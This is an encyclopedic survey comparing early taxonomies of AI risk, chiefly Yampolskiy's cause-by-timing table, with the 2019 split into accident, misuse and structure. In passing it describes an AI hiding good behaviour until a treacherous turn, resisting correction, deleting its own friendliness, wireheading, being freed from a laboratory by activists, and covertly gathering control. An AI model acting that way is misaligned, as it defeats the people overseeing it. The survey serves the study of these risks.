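# Classifications of AI risk pathways before the accident, misuse and structure split

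## What these classifications sorted, and the 2019 split they are compared with

A classification of AI risk pathways sorts the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm. A pathway is the sequence of causes by which an AI system becomes dangerous or does harm. Some schemes sort pathways by what went wrong, others by who built the system, when it became dangerous or how bad the outcome is. A small group of researchers published several such schemes between about 2009 and 2018, mostly with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction in mind. None became the standard. Much policy writing has since adopted a simpler division into accidents, misuse and structure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* in February 2019.

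### What sorting is for

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued for sorting pathways because handling a dangerous system properly requires understanding how it became dangerous. He observed that popular films and books favour a single route, in which machines become self-aware and rebel, and he thought this was probably the least likely one. A list of routes corrects for that narrowness, but it can have gaps of its own. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included an entry called "Something unforeseen" in each of his four lists of ways humanity could lose its future. The entry acknowledges that a list may be incomplete but doesn't indicate where to look for what is missing. A grid that crosses two features, such as cause and timing, is more helpful because an empty cell shows a combination that may have been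 overlooked.

Sorting also helps people assign remedies. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) describes going through the pathways in existing taxonomies one by one and finding methods that close off each pathway or make it less likely. After a while the same methods keep coming up, and any pathway left without an adequate method is an open problem. Overlapping categories do no harm here, since a pathway listed twice is checked twice.

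Overlap matters when estimating probabilities. Bostrom described a direct way to estimate the chance of success, which is to assign a probability to each way of failing and subtract the sum from one.

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The formula holds only if no two entries cover the same event and the list leaves nothing out. If a scenario with a 10% probability appears under two headings, the formula subtracts 20 percentage points from the estimate instead of 10. A scheme with overlaps or gaps can still work well for assigning remedies, but not for calculating the estimate.

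The feature a classification sorts by matters as much as the length of its list. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which describes a database of AI risks compiled at MIT, includes the example of a person using a large language model, a program that generates text, to write fake news for political gain. A classification by cause would put this under deliberate human acts, and one by timing would put it after deployment, since the model was already in use. One by responsible agent would put it under the user, and perhaps also the company that let the model write such things. One by outcome would put it under a misinformed public, which is bad but something a society can recover from.

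Suppose instead that the model makes up the same story without being told to, while summarising the day's news, and a newspaper prints it. The public is just as misinformed, so a scheme that sorts by outcome puts both cases in the same category, while one that sorts by cause separates them. Sorting by timing is harder, because the flaw was in the model before its release but the damage came afterwards.

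### One superintelligence as the baseline

The schemes share a vocabulary, mostly drawn from a single story about how AI might develop. The story starts with narrow AI, which is capable in one or a few domains, such as chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would greatly exceed them in nearly all. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished sharply between narrow AI and AGI but said they did so only for simplicity.

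In this story, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves its own design, which makes it better at finding the next improvement. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

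In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky used a comparison with the first nuclear reactor to explain why an intelligence explosion could follow slow progress in AI research. Suppose that each improvement leads on average to k further improvements. If k is 0.9994, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − k), or roughly 1,700, improvements in total. If k is 1.0006, the chain grows for as long as k stays above one. Researchers who add to a system slowly and steadily could therefore cross the threshold without any change in their pace of work to warn them. The argument is weakest in assuming that k stays above one. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected that there are no good examples of algorithms that people could improve indefinitely.

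Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it hard if an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, and soft if it proceeds slowly enough for people to keep intervening. They also thought that one could turn into the other. While people still do half of the development work, automating the other half can at most double its speed, and much larger speedups come only as the human share approaches zero. A soft takeoff might therefore seem safe to everyone for a decade and then become hard.

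After a hard takeoff, the leading system might hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. It could use that advantage to become a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order. A world government would also be a singleton. An AI that could gain such an advantage has a reason to behave well while it is weak. The treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that has behaved cooperatively turns against its makers. Because this could happen, an AI's good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that it will stay cooperative.

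Writers before 2019 had several reasons to take this story as their baseline. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reconstruct the main argument in three steps. First, AI capabilities will jump, producing a goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the rest of the world. Second, almost any goal it might have would lead to catastrophe, because gathering resources and resisting interference help with nearly every goal. Third, building it therefore ends in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful. The first step makes the danger a single machine, and Yudkowsky called such a rapid rise his "default scenario".

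Caution was another reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the view that safety work should assume the worst case, a hard takeoff, because it leaves the least time to correct errors. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treated absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption: if an AI would hurt people once it had magical powers, its design is wrong even if it never gets them. The available tools also mattered. According to Burden and colleagues, theorists in the 2000s modelled an AI system as a rational agent that maximises expected value. They could reason about such an agent without knowing how it would be built, which was useful when every existing system was narrow.

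The baseline had doubters from early on. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted the argument that a soft takeoff would be just as bad, because several AGIs would then compete and the ones with the least respect for human values would win. The economist Robin Hanson expected AGI to make the economy double in months, but he saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. Later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that slightly worse versions usually come before a new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. Burden and colleagues think the case for existential risk holds despite his objection, because there are plausible scenarios in which AI improves gradually and people still lose control of it. A classification designed around one sudden superintelligence may have no obvious place for those scenarios.

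### Forerunners, 2002 to 2014

Bostrom classified threats to humanity in general, and AI was one among many. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he sorted these risks by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humans survive but never develop into a much more advanced, "posthuman" civilisation. In a "shriek", they become posthuman, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

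AI appears in two of the four types, bangs and shrieks. Because the types are sorted by outcome, the same mistake can fall under either. A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked, which would be a bang. A badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals can be a shriek. Sorting by outcome also groups that failure with a shriek in which nothing has malfunctioned, where a small group of people control the first superintelligence and choose its goals to suit themselves.

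Bostrom's 2002 paper comes closest to the later idea of structural risk in its passages on nanotechnology. He listed deliberate and accidental misuse as separate entries but acknowledged that the line between them can blur, because military competition may lead to uses of a technology that carry an unavoidable risk of serious accidents. He also described two rivals with dominant incentives to build up their arsenals and, in a crisis, to strike first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call that structural, but Bostrom discussed it within individual entries instead of giving it its own heading.

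Yudkowsky's *HUMOR* (2003) is a joke "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table", posted to a mailing list as a supplement to a role-playing game. It lists failures without sorting them. Players whose attempt to build a benevolent AI had gone badly wrong rolled three ten-sided dice to get one of 28 results, numbered 3 to 30. In one, the AI takes every spoken request literally and grants it as a wish. In another, the AI carefully implements whatever the United Nations General Assembly approves by majority vote. The two most likely results, 16 and 17, each have a 7.5% chance. In one, the AI explodes and injures anyone within 30 metres. In the other, it announces that its machines will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, after which nothing seems to happen. In entry 22, the AI was in unbearable pain throughout its development, and the beings it imagined were real and died when it stopped imagining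 them. Researchers later took the worry about such suffering seriously.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter divided failures into philosophical and technical ones. In a philosophical failure, the programmers choose the wrong target. His example was programmers who sincerely believe that communism will make everyone happy and build an AI to implement it. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the programmers think it does. His example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and to base their values on that recognition. Such a machine might work well while it was weak but, once powerful, fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

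Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*. He wrote that he had used reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky had confused this framework with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. The objection affects whether Hibbard's design was a good example, but the division doesn't depend on that example. Both kinds of failure in the division concern well-meaning programmers, so it leaves out people who build a harmful AI on purpose.

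Sotala and Yampolskiy first issued their survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, as a technical report in 2013, and the journal version came out in December 2014. They sorted responses to the risk into proposals for society, such as regulating research; external constraints on an AGI, such as confinement; and internal designs that would make it safe. They gave two lines of argument for the danger. One was the sudden jump. In the other, which needed no jump, firms replace workers with machines because it is profitable, AGIs make more and more of the decisions, and replacing the AGIs becomes ever harder. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the owners of AGIs might use them to seize power, but said they were focusing on harm from AGIs whose owners meant well.

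### The 2019 split

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both then affiliated with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, the first two of their three perspectives, was already a prevailing approach in the field. Misuse risk comes from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone makes a realistic fake video for political disruption. Accident risk comes from AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Under this division, the political operative's use of the language model is misuse, while the model inventing the same story unprompted is an accident.

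They complained that people who take either perspective tend to consider only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there are more places to interrupt it.

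They illustrated this with the railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation of how the First World War began, interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. States that mostly wanted to defend themselves had to make that decision under great uncertainty. On this view, the railways contributed to the war and to its size, even though nobody had misused them and the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but their argument depends only on the claim that a technology can do harm in this way.

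Structural risk is harm that arises because AI changes, or is shaped by, the incentives and environment in which people act. A thought experiment separates it from misuse and accidents. Someone worried about misuse imagines that a malicious person had different motives or no access to the technology, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases, changing one agent could significantly lower the risk. The structural perspective focuses on situations where such a change would leave the risk about the same, because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

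AI and structure can influence each other. The authors' main example of AI changing the structure was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. By improving how data is collected and processed, AI might let a rival track submarines and mobile missiles that were previously safe. A state that fears losing them has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without any AI system taking part in the fighting. The authors left open how plausible this scenario is. They saw similar mechanisms in cyber conflict, monopoly, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

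Structure also shapes AI. Competition can push people to accept dangers they can clearly see, and this can contribute to an accident that appears technical, as it did in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Better engineering would make such weapons less prone to accidents but would not remove the reason for deploying them early.

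This second direction means that one event can be both an accident and a structural failure, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the perspectives as complementary. Anyone who treats the three categories as mutually exclusive and adds up their probabilities will count some events twice. The split also leaves out matters that were important in the older schemes. It does not distinguish systems that became dangerous before deployment from those that became dangerous afterward, it does not grade outcomes, and the article never mentions superintelligence.

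The 2019 split added other experts and remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists, since many of them study how wars or segregation come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They argued that when a situation itself rewards risky behaviour, one company or country can often do little alone, so people have to change their behaviour together. That requires a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. They warned that even these do not guarantee success.

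## Yampolskiy's table of causes and timing (2015)

Yampolskiy classified AI systems by how they became hazardous. He borrowed the term "hazard" from Bostrom, who meant a threat that comes mainly from how well a program thinks rather than from the equipment it controls at the start. Yampolskiy's taxonomy crosses the cause of the hazard with the time it arose, giving a table with eight cells.

The two rows are the stages at which a system can acquire its dangerous properties, before and after deployment. The four columns are causes. Three are external: somebody acts on purpose, somebody designs the system badly, or the danger comes from the system's surroundings. The fourth, which Yampolskiy labelled "independently", is internal and covers changes that a system makes to itself. His table contains only the letters a to h, which refer to sections of the paper. The version below replaces each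 letter with an example from its section.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A tester sabotages the software | Programmers choose goals that conflict with human values | A complete AI arrives in a signal from space | A small AI improves itself and develops its own goals |
| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the system's goal | The system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | An AI that passed every test turns against its makers |

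### From sabotage to cosmic rays

Yampolskiy's category of deliberate harm before deployment covers military, criminal and sabotaged systems. He thought the main examples then were robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons, and he claimed, without giving a source, that militaries funded most AI researchers. A human still had to approve a drone's decision to kill, but he saw this as a logistical limitation that armies could remove at any time. Criminals could also write software that breaks the law for them and shields them from responsibility, and he cited a news story about Swiss authorities "arresting" a program for buying drugs and a fake passport. Even when a project's designers are honest, a programmer, tester or janitor might alter the code, hackers might break in before release, or someone might deliberately supply unsafe training data.

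After deployment, people can turn a safe system into an unsafe one. The simplest way is to order it to do something illegal, which Yampolskiy expected to become easier once companies sold off-the-shelf AI to which buyers "just add goals". Someone could also lie to the system so that it acts on false information. A hacker could make an AI designed to cure cancer try to cause as many cases as possible just by reversing the sign of its fitness function, the score it tries to raise. An AI that cared about its own survival, or somebody else's, could be blackmailed. Hackers or campaigners for machine rights could also help an unsafe AI escape from the laboratory where researchers were testing it.

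Yampolskiy thought mistakes before deployment were probably the most discussed source of danger. They include ordinary bugs, a fitness function that gives one consideration too much weight, and goals that disregard human safety. Someone might base an AI on the uploaded brain of an unvetted person, which could give a much more powerful system ordinary human greed and envy. Teaching machines to respond emotionally might make them less rational. Designers might also fail to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. That mistake makes the others worse, because a system that protects itself from modification also keeps people from fixing its bugs.

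The mistakes Yampolskiy listed after deployment range from trivial to catastrophic. A system that takes spoken commands might confuse "recognize speech" with "wreck a nice beach", and one that reads its user's thoughts might carry out a nightmare. Users might give careless or conflicting commands. Artificial lawyers might find dangerous loopholes, and artificial accountants might bring down the economy. Even a system that only answers questions could become dangerous if it tried to obtain more computing power by any means. An AI protecting humanity might act like an overly strict parent and leave people no free will. He also considered an "intelligence overflow", in which a system gets so far ahead of people that it can no more communicate with them than people can with bacteria.

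Before deployment, the environment column covers complete AI systems that people find instead of designing. Such a system might arrive in a signal picked up during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence or turn up in an automated search through the space of possible minds. It might also come from uploading an animal's brain or from running inactive "junk" DNA as a computer program. After deployment, the examples are all hardware faults. Cosmic rays and manufacturing defects occasionally flip a single bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If one bit recorded that the system was friendly, flipping it would make the system unfriendly. Yampolskiy accepted that this was very unlikely but thought designers should still address it.

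The last column is about recursive self-improvement. A small "seed" AI might become self-aware or emotional as it improves itself and stop following its built-in rules. It would probably need more and more resources, and acquiring them could harm all life on Earth. Once it was more capable than people, it could go wrong in many more ways. It might wirehead, which means stimulating its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. It might compare its beliefs with the real world, conclude that its friendliness is a bias that reason doesn't require, and delete it. Its internal modules might conflict over their sub-goals. If it developed emotions, it might become a "Robin Hood" AI that steals from the rich and gives to the poor. It might also behave well for years before making a treacherous turn.

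### Is deliberate design the most dangerous pathway?

Most AI safety research in 2015 dealt with poor design. Yampolskiy argued that the field's most important problem was instead AI deliberately made malevolent. He reasoned that a malicious designer can build in every other kind of unsafe component, which makes this type of AI the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. Yampolskiy (2023) repeated the claim in Chinese in the webinar slides *Future of AI, Safety & Security*, beneath a summary of the same four causes.

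The first half of the claim rests on a simple argument. If a capable and malicious builder could copy any faulty design, then any dangerous AI system that could arise by accident could also be built on purpose. The worst system someone could build on purpose would therefore be at least as harmful as the worst that could arise by accident.

max harm(D) ≥ max harm(A)

This compares worst cases, and the worst accident may be as harmful as the worst malicious act. If an accident could cause human extinction, malice could do more harm only by causing something worse than extinction.

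Not every fault that a builder adds makes a system more dangerous. An AI that wireheads may stop attacking anyone, and one that mishears commands may attack the wrong target. An army wants weapons that obey, so it must keep most of the table's faults out of them. Only a builder who wants destruction for its own sake could leave them in, and even then some faults would interfere with others.

Setting priorities also requires knowing how likely each pathway is, because a pathway's expected harm is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malevolent AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and would kill a billion people, while an accidentally dangerous one has a 1 in 50 chance and would kill 100 million. The malevolent AI would be ten times as deadly, but its expected death toll would be 1 million, compared with 2 million for the accident. Different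 numbers could reverse the result. Yampolskiy gave no probabilities, so his argument about severity doesn't show that malevolent design is the most important problem.

The computer scientist Benoît Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, read the table as covering every path to a dangerous system, regardless of its likelihood or the damage it would do. That is a fair description of the table, but the ranking of deliberate design needs both quantities. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, came closer to addressing likelihood. They wrote that it is important to understand how prevalent attempts to create malevolent AI will be and how many agents might make them, but they listed possible builders without estimating either.

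The probability also depends on what counts as malevolent. If armed drones and cyber weapons count, people have certainly built dangerous AI on purpose, though most of these systems can do only limited harm. Under a narrower definition that covers only systems "maximally unfriendly by design", the possible harm is enormous, but Yampolskiy could not point to an existing example. The case for putting malice first looks strongest when it combines the likelihood of the weapons with the severity of the hypothetical superintelligence.

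He seems to have noticed part of this difficulty. Yampolskiy (2016) presented the paper, *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence*, at a workshop in Phoenix that February. The text is almost the same as the 2015 version, but he added a sentence to the conclusion, stating that deciding what is a malevolent AI and what is merely a slightly more effective military weapon becomes an important problem for AI safety research. The addition follows his claim that very little can be done to prevent malevolent AI until creating it is a crime. Such a law would need a definition that separates the crime from ordinary weapons development, and he didn't offer one.

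The second half of the claim, that deliberate harm is the hardest to defend against, has better support. If a number in an AI's fitness function changed from positive to negative, the AI would behave just as badly whether a cosmic ray or a hacker caused the change. Engineers can guard against cosmic rays by storing extra copies of the number and checking that they agree, but a hacker may learn about this defence and adapt by changing all the copies.

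But a hard problem isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Yampolskiy thought that little could be done about deliberate harm once AI was widespread. He mentioned the proposal that an early, benevolent superintelligence might become a singleton and prevent anyone from building malevolent AIs. He thought this was very likely to fail, because the AIs might arrive in the wrong order or the singleton might not be capable enough. If he was right, work on malevolent AI is worthwhile mostly before AI becomes widespread. After that, an additional researcher might do more good by preventing accidents.

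### Do the sceptics' objections apply to malevolent AI?

Yampolskiy saw another advantage in focusing on malice. People he called "AI risk deniers" argued that the supposed dangers of future AI were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. He replied that this criticism doesn't apply to AIs deliberately built to be dangerous.

One of the two critics he cited was Richard Loosemore, who wrote *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a scenario in which programmers tell a superintelligence to make people happy, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore considered such stories incoherent. He argued that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its calculations short. Its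 programmers would also tell it that the drip is not what they meant. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusion as infallible while knowing that it isn't.

To avoid the problem, he suggested that part of the program, which he called checking code, could compare the AI's motives with the programmers' stated intentions. He also recommended designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine what the system does, so that no single badly worded goal can control its behaviour. He argued that the human mind works this way, so about seven billion examples already existed. He thought even a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction in itself and move towards such a design.

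As Yampolskiy claimed, this objection does not apply to malevolent AI. If the programmers intend to kill people, checking code that compares the AI's motives with their intentions will find nothing to correct. An AI that redesigned itself to make the checking code more secure would only follow a murderous plan more faithfully. Human minds aren't a reassuring model either, because some people with ordinary brains commit atrocities on purpose.

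Other sceptical arguments don't depend on the designers' good intentions. Loosemore observed that, as of 2014, nobody had built an AGI and the consensus seemed to be that nobody would soon. If AGI is far away, so is malevolent AGI, although the drones and malicious software in the table don't require AGI. Another argument is that greater intelligence leads to more cooperative or ethical behaviour. If that were true, a superintelligence built to do evil might abandon that purpose.

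Answering this second argument requires a reason to think that a system can be both highly intelligent and wicked. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This is a version of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's idea that an artificial agent's intelligence and final goals are independent. If Armstrong is right, malevolent superintelligence is possible, but so is a superintelligence with a bad goal that its makers chose by mistake. His argument therefore answers the objection in both cases and gives no reason to treat malice as the greater concern.

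There is also a tension with Yampolskiy's own account of self-improvement, in which advanced systems would be able to remove artificially added friendliness because reason doesn't require it. Reason doesn't require malice either, so if self-improving systems tend to discard whatever their makers added, a malevolent AI might discard its hatred of people. It could still be dangerous because it would still need resources, but its maker's intentions would no longer explain the danger. Yampolskiy didn't explain why self-improvement would threaten friendliness but not malice.

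Even where Yampolskiy's reply to the sceptics succeeds, it shows only that they couldn't undermine AI safety as "a significant sub-field of cybersecurity". A critic like Loosemore could accept this, agree that the police should pursue people who write software meant to kill, and still think that research on well-meaning designers' mistakes is a waste of time.

### Problems with the sorting rule

The table places a system in the row for the stage at which it acquires its dangerous property. Yampolskiy allowed for problems that enter at both stages, but his section on mistakes after deployment begins with undetected bugs, design errors and misaligned goals that the system "may still contain" once people are using it. By the table's rule, all of these belong in the row before deployment, even though the harm comes later. A careless command from a user does belong in the row after deployment,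 because nothing dangerous has happened until the user gives it. The cell for mistakes after deployment therefore mixes new faults with older ones that have only just become visible.

Otjacques ran into the same difficulty when he applied the table to machine learning in a paper for a business ethics course. He put programming bugs under mistakes before deployment and undetected bugs under mistakes after it. But an undetected bug was also in the program before release, so his two entries differ only in whether anyone had noticed the bug. A better table would record both when the fault entered the system and when it first did harm.

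In one of Otjacques's examples, researchers put stickers on road signs, and a sign-recognition program mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign under every test condition. Otjacques classified this as deliberate harm after deployment, but the stickers exploited a weakness that was in the program from the start. The case is therefore also a mistake before deployment, and it calls for both catching vandals and training more robust programs.

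Several of Yampolskiy's examples may be in the wrong category. He lists an AI that activists free from a laboratory under deliberate harm after deployment, but it was unsafe before they freed it and its makers never meant to deploy it. Some of his examples of mistakes after deployment involve a system that keeps evolving until nobody can understand or predict it, which seems more like an internal cause. IBM's question-answering system Watson started swearing after learning from bad data, and he listed this among the internal causes even though the data came from outside. In his later slides, he gave bad data as an example of an engineering mistake.

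Whether something is a mistake can also depend on who is judging. One of Yampolskiy's examples of a mistake before deployment is an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce Sharia law. He observed that people in the West might consider it malevolent, and that the Islamic State might think the same of an AI the West had correctly designed to enforce liberal democracy. Both systems do what their makers want, so someone who objects to either would more naturally put it under "on purpose". The table works best where everybody agrees on what the system should do, and Yampolskiy acknowledged that communities with different moral codes will disagree about which systems are safe.

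Yampolskiy also conceded that the difference between the two rows is "very blurry" for self-improving systems, because a system that keeps rewriting itself has no finished version for its makers to release. He suggested dividing these systems by whether they had yet exceeded human abilities, and wrote his last section on that basis. As a result, the bottom row means "after release" in three columns and "after becoming superhuman" in the fourth. An AI that became superhuman in a laboratory would go in the bottom row even if nobody had deployed it.

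Yampolskiy also admits that most types of problem could go in several cells, and he put each one where he thought it was most likely to occur. Each placement therefore depends on a judgement about probability that readers cannot check from the paper. Because the cells overlap, adding up the probabilities for all eight would not give the total risk.

### Groups of safe AIs and unemployment

In Yampolskiy's table, "environment" refers to physical surroundings and AI systems of unknown origin, not to the incentives and competitive pressures that Zwetsloot and Dafoe later discussed under structure. The table has no column for markets, rivalries or institutions, so a company that releases an unsafe system because its competitors are about to release theirs would be classified only as having made a mistake, or perhaps as having acted on purpose.

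Yampolskiy came closest to structural risk in a single sentence about groups. He wrote that AIs that collaborate may become dangerous even if each of them is safe, since the whole is frequently greater than the sum of its parts. He gave no example, but one could be trading programs that sell shares when prices fall. One such program may be harmless by itself. When many run at once, the first sales lower the price, which causes further sales, and the market may crash even though every program has worked as its designers intended.

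Yampolskiy placed the sentence among the internal causes after deployment. That column is for systems that modify themselves, but the trading programs don't need to change to cause a crash. Their designers didn't intend one, and a tester who examined each program separately would find no bug. The danger comes from how the programs interact, which none of the four columns covers. Otjacques repeated the point in one sentence and didn't develop it either.

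Unemployment doesn't appear in any of the eight cells of Yampolskiy's table, although his conclusion describes a spectrum from completely benign AI systems to completely evil ones and gives competition with human workers as a mild danger. A machine that replaces a worker may work exactly as its owner intended, with no fault and no intent to harm anyone. "Mild" is a reasonable description of one such machine, but the effect on a society depends on how many employers buy them, how quickly, and what happens to the workers afterwards. A table that classifies systems one at a time can't record these factors.

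He also mentioned wars between AIs, and well-designed, benign systems that are risky because they are too complex or act faster than people can respond. These too are difficult to place in the table. Later in 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy divided the ways an AI could become malevolent by whether the designer intended them, and counted both design mistakes and hardware failures as unintentional. This is close to the division between misuse and accidents that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found prevailing in 2019. Like the original table, it has no clear place for a market crash among programs that each work as intended.

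## Malevolent AI and the people who might build it (2016)

Pistono and Yampolskiy asked who would build a harmful AI on purpose. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on making AI safe but, as far as the two authors knew, none on how somebody might make it malevolent. In computer security, specialists publish ways of breaking into systems as well as tools for protecting them, and defenders learn from the published attacks. Pistono and Yampolskiy followed this model, hoping that AI safety researchers could learn from an account of malevolent AI.

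### Eleven possible builders

The paper lists eleven kinds of people or organisations that might try to build a malevolent AI, with a motive for each. The authors describe the list as very far from complete.

| Possible builder | Motive |
|---|---|
| Militaries | Dominance, through cyber weapons and robot soldiers |
| Governments | Hegemony, control over people, or the fall of other governments |
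| Corporations | Monopoly, by destroying competitors illegally |
| Villains | Taking over the world |
| Malicious hackers | Stealing information or resources, or destroying computer infrastructure |
| Doomsday cults | Bringing about the end of the world |
| Depressed people | Suicide by AI |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books |
| Criminals | Avoiding risk and responsibility by letting software act for them |
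| AI risk deniers | Showing that AI is not dangerous, and so ignoring caution |
| Unethical AI safety researchers | Justifying their funding and jobs |

Few of these builders want a catastrophe. Most want money, power or safety from prosecution, and an AI that served those aims well would leave the world largely intact. The risk denier doesn't want to hurt anyone, so a disaster caused by the denier's carelessness would be an accident.

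The rest of the paper also makes little use of the builders' motives. In Pistono and Yampolskiy's description of what a malevolent AI might do to economies, governments and armies, the AI hides from people and gathers control in the same way no matter who built it. But a criminal who wants software to take the blame for drug deals presumably doesn't want it to take over the world.

The authors discussed two social conditions that would make malevolent AI more likely. One is the absence of an oversight board. Governments have banned or severely restricted some research, such as human cloning and biochemical weapons, and Yampolskiy had proposed that experts also review AI projects to judge whether each might lead to AGI. The authors thought such a board was very unlikely to stop dangerous projects altogether but could limit or at least slow them. They expected anyone planning a malevolent AI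 to benefit from public confusion about the danger and from any country that stayed outside a treaty.

The other condition is secrecy. If a group keeps its software and hardware proprietary, outsiders can't inspect them, and copyright, patents or claims of national security may protect the secret. Pistono and Yampolskiy even called non-free software unethical because of this risk. They also acknowledged that publishing an AI's source code could let people with little technical skill turn a safe system into a malevolent one. They suggested that more people have historically wanted to fix software than to abuse it, but admitted they had no clear solution.

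Neither condition helps much in identifying a malevolent project, because nearly every honest project also meets both. Ordinary companies keep their code secret, and in 2016 no global board existed to review anyone's work. The two conditions make more sense as reasons why nobody would notice a malevolent project in time.

### Wanting a catastrophe and causing one

A list of possible builders doesn't separate people who want a catastrophe from those who might merely cause one. Torres (2016) drew that distinction for technology in general in *Agential Risks*. In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres credited the astronomer Martin Rees and others with the underlying distinction between terror, where an agent intends the catastrophe, and error, where an agent causes it by accident. The distinction concerns only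 intentions, so the outcomes may be equally bad.

Torres complained that researchers had studied dangerous tools in detail but had hardly examined the agents who might use them. A tool does harm only when an agent uses it. A peaceful world might be safe even with many devastating technologies, while a warlike world might destroy itself with just one. The main danger is probably error in the peaceful world and terror in the warlike one.

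Torres explored who would intend extinction by imagining a doomsday button within everyone's reach. Someone who pressed it knowingly would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. States and political terrorists usually don't meet both conditions, because they want to change or rule the world and need to survive to do so. Torres found no notable group that had met both. Very few of the eleven builders would meet them. A depressed person may want to die without wanting to kill anyone else, a villain needs people to rule, and a psychopath who wants a place in history needs other people to survive and remember them.

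Five types of agent remained in Torres's typology: superintelligence, people with idiosyncratic grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Some of these were more likely to cause permanent stagnation than extinction, for example by imposing a worldwide dictatorship. Superintelligence is on the list because Torres counted an AI as an agent rather than a tool once it reached human-level intelligence and could make its own decisions. A programmer who deliberately made a superintelligence hostile would also be an agential risk, but a less direct one.

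*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, added superpowers to the five types because they had created most of the global risks of the twentieth century. A later reassessment, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separated agents' aims from their motives and distinguished four aims: killing much of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence and causing extinction. Two cults with the same beliefs could therefore belong in different categories if their aims differed, and a cult could share a category with a lone misanthrope.

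Torres thought that far more agents might cause an existential catastrophe by accident than on purpose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that 500 people in a world of 10 billion have access to a doomsday button, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one happens within a decade is

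1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

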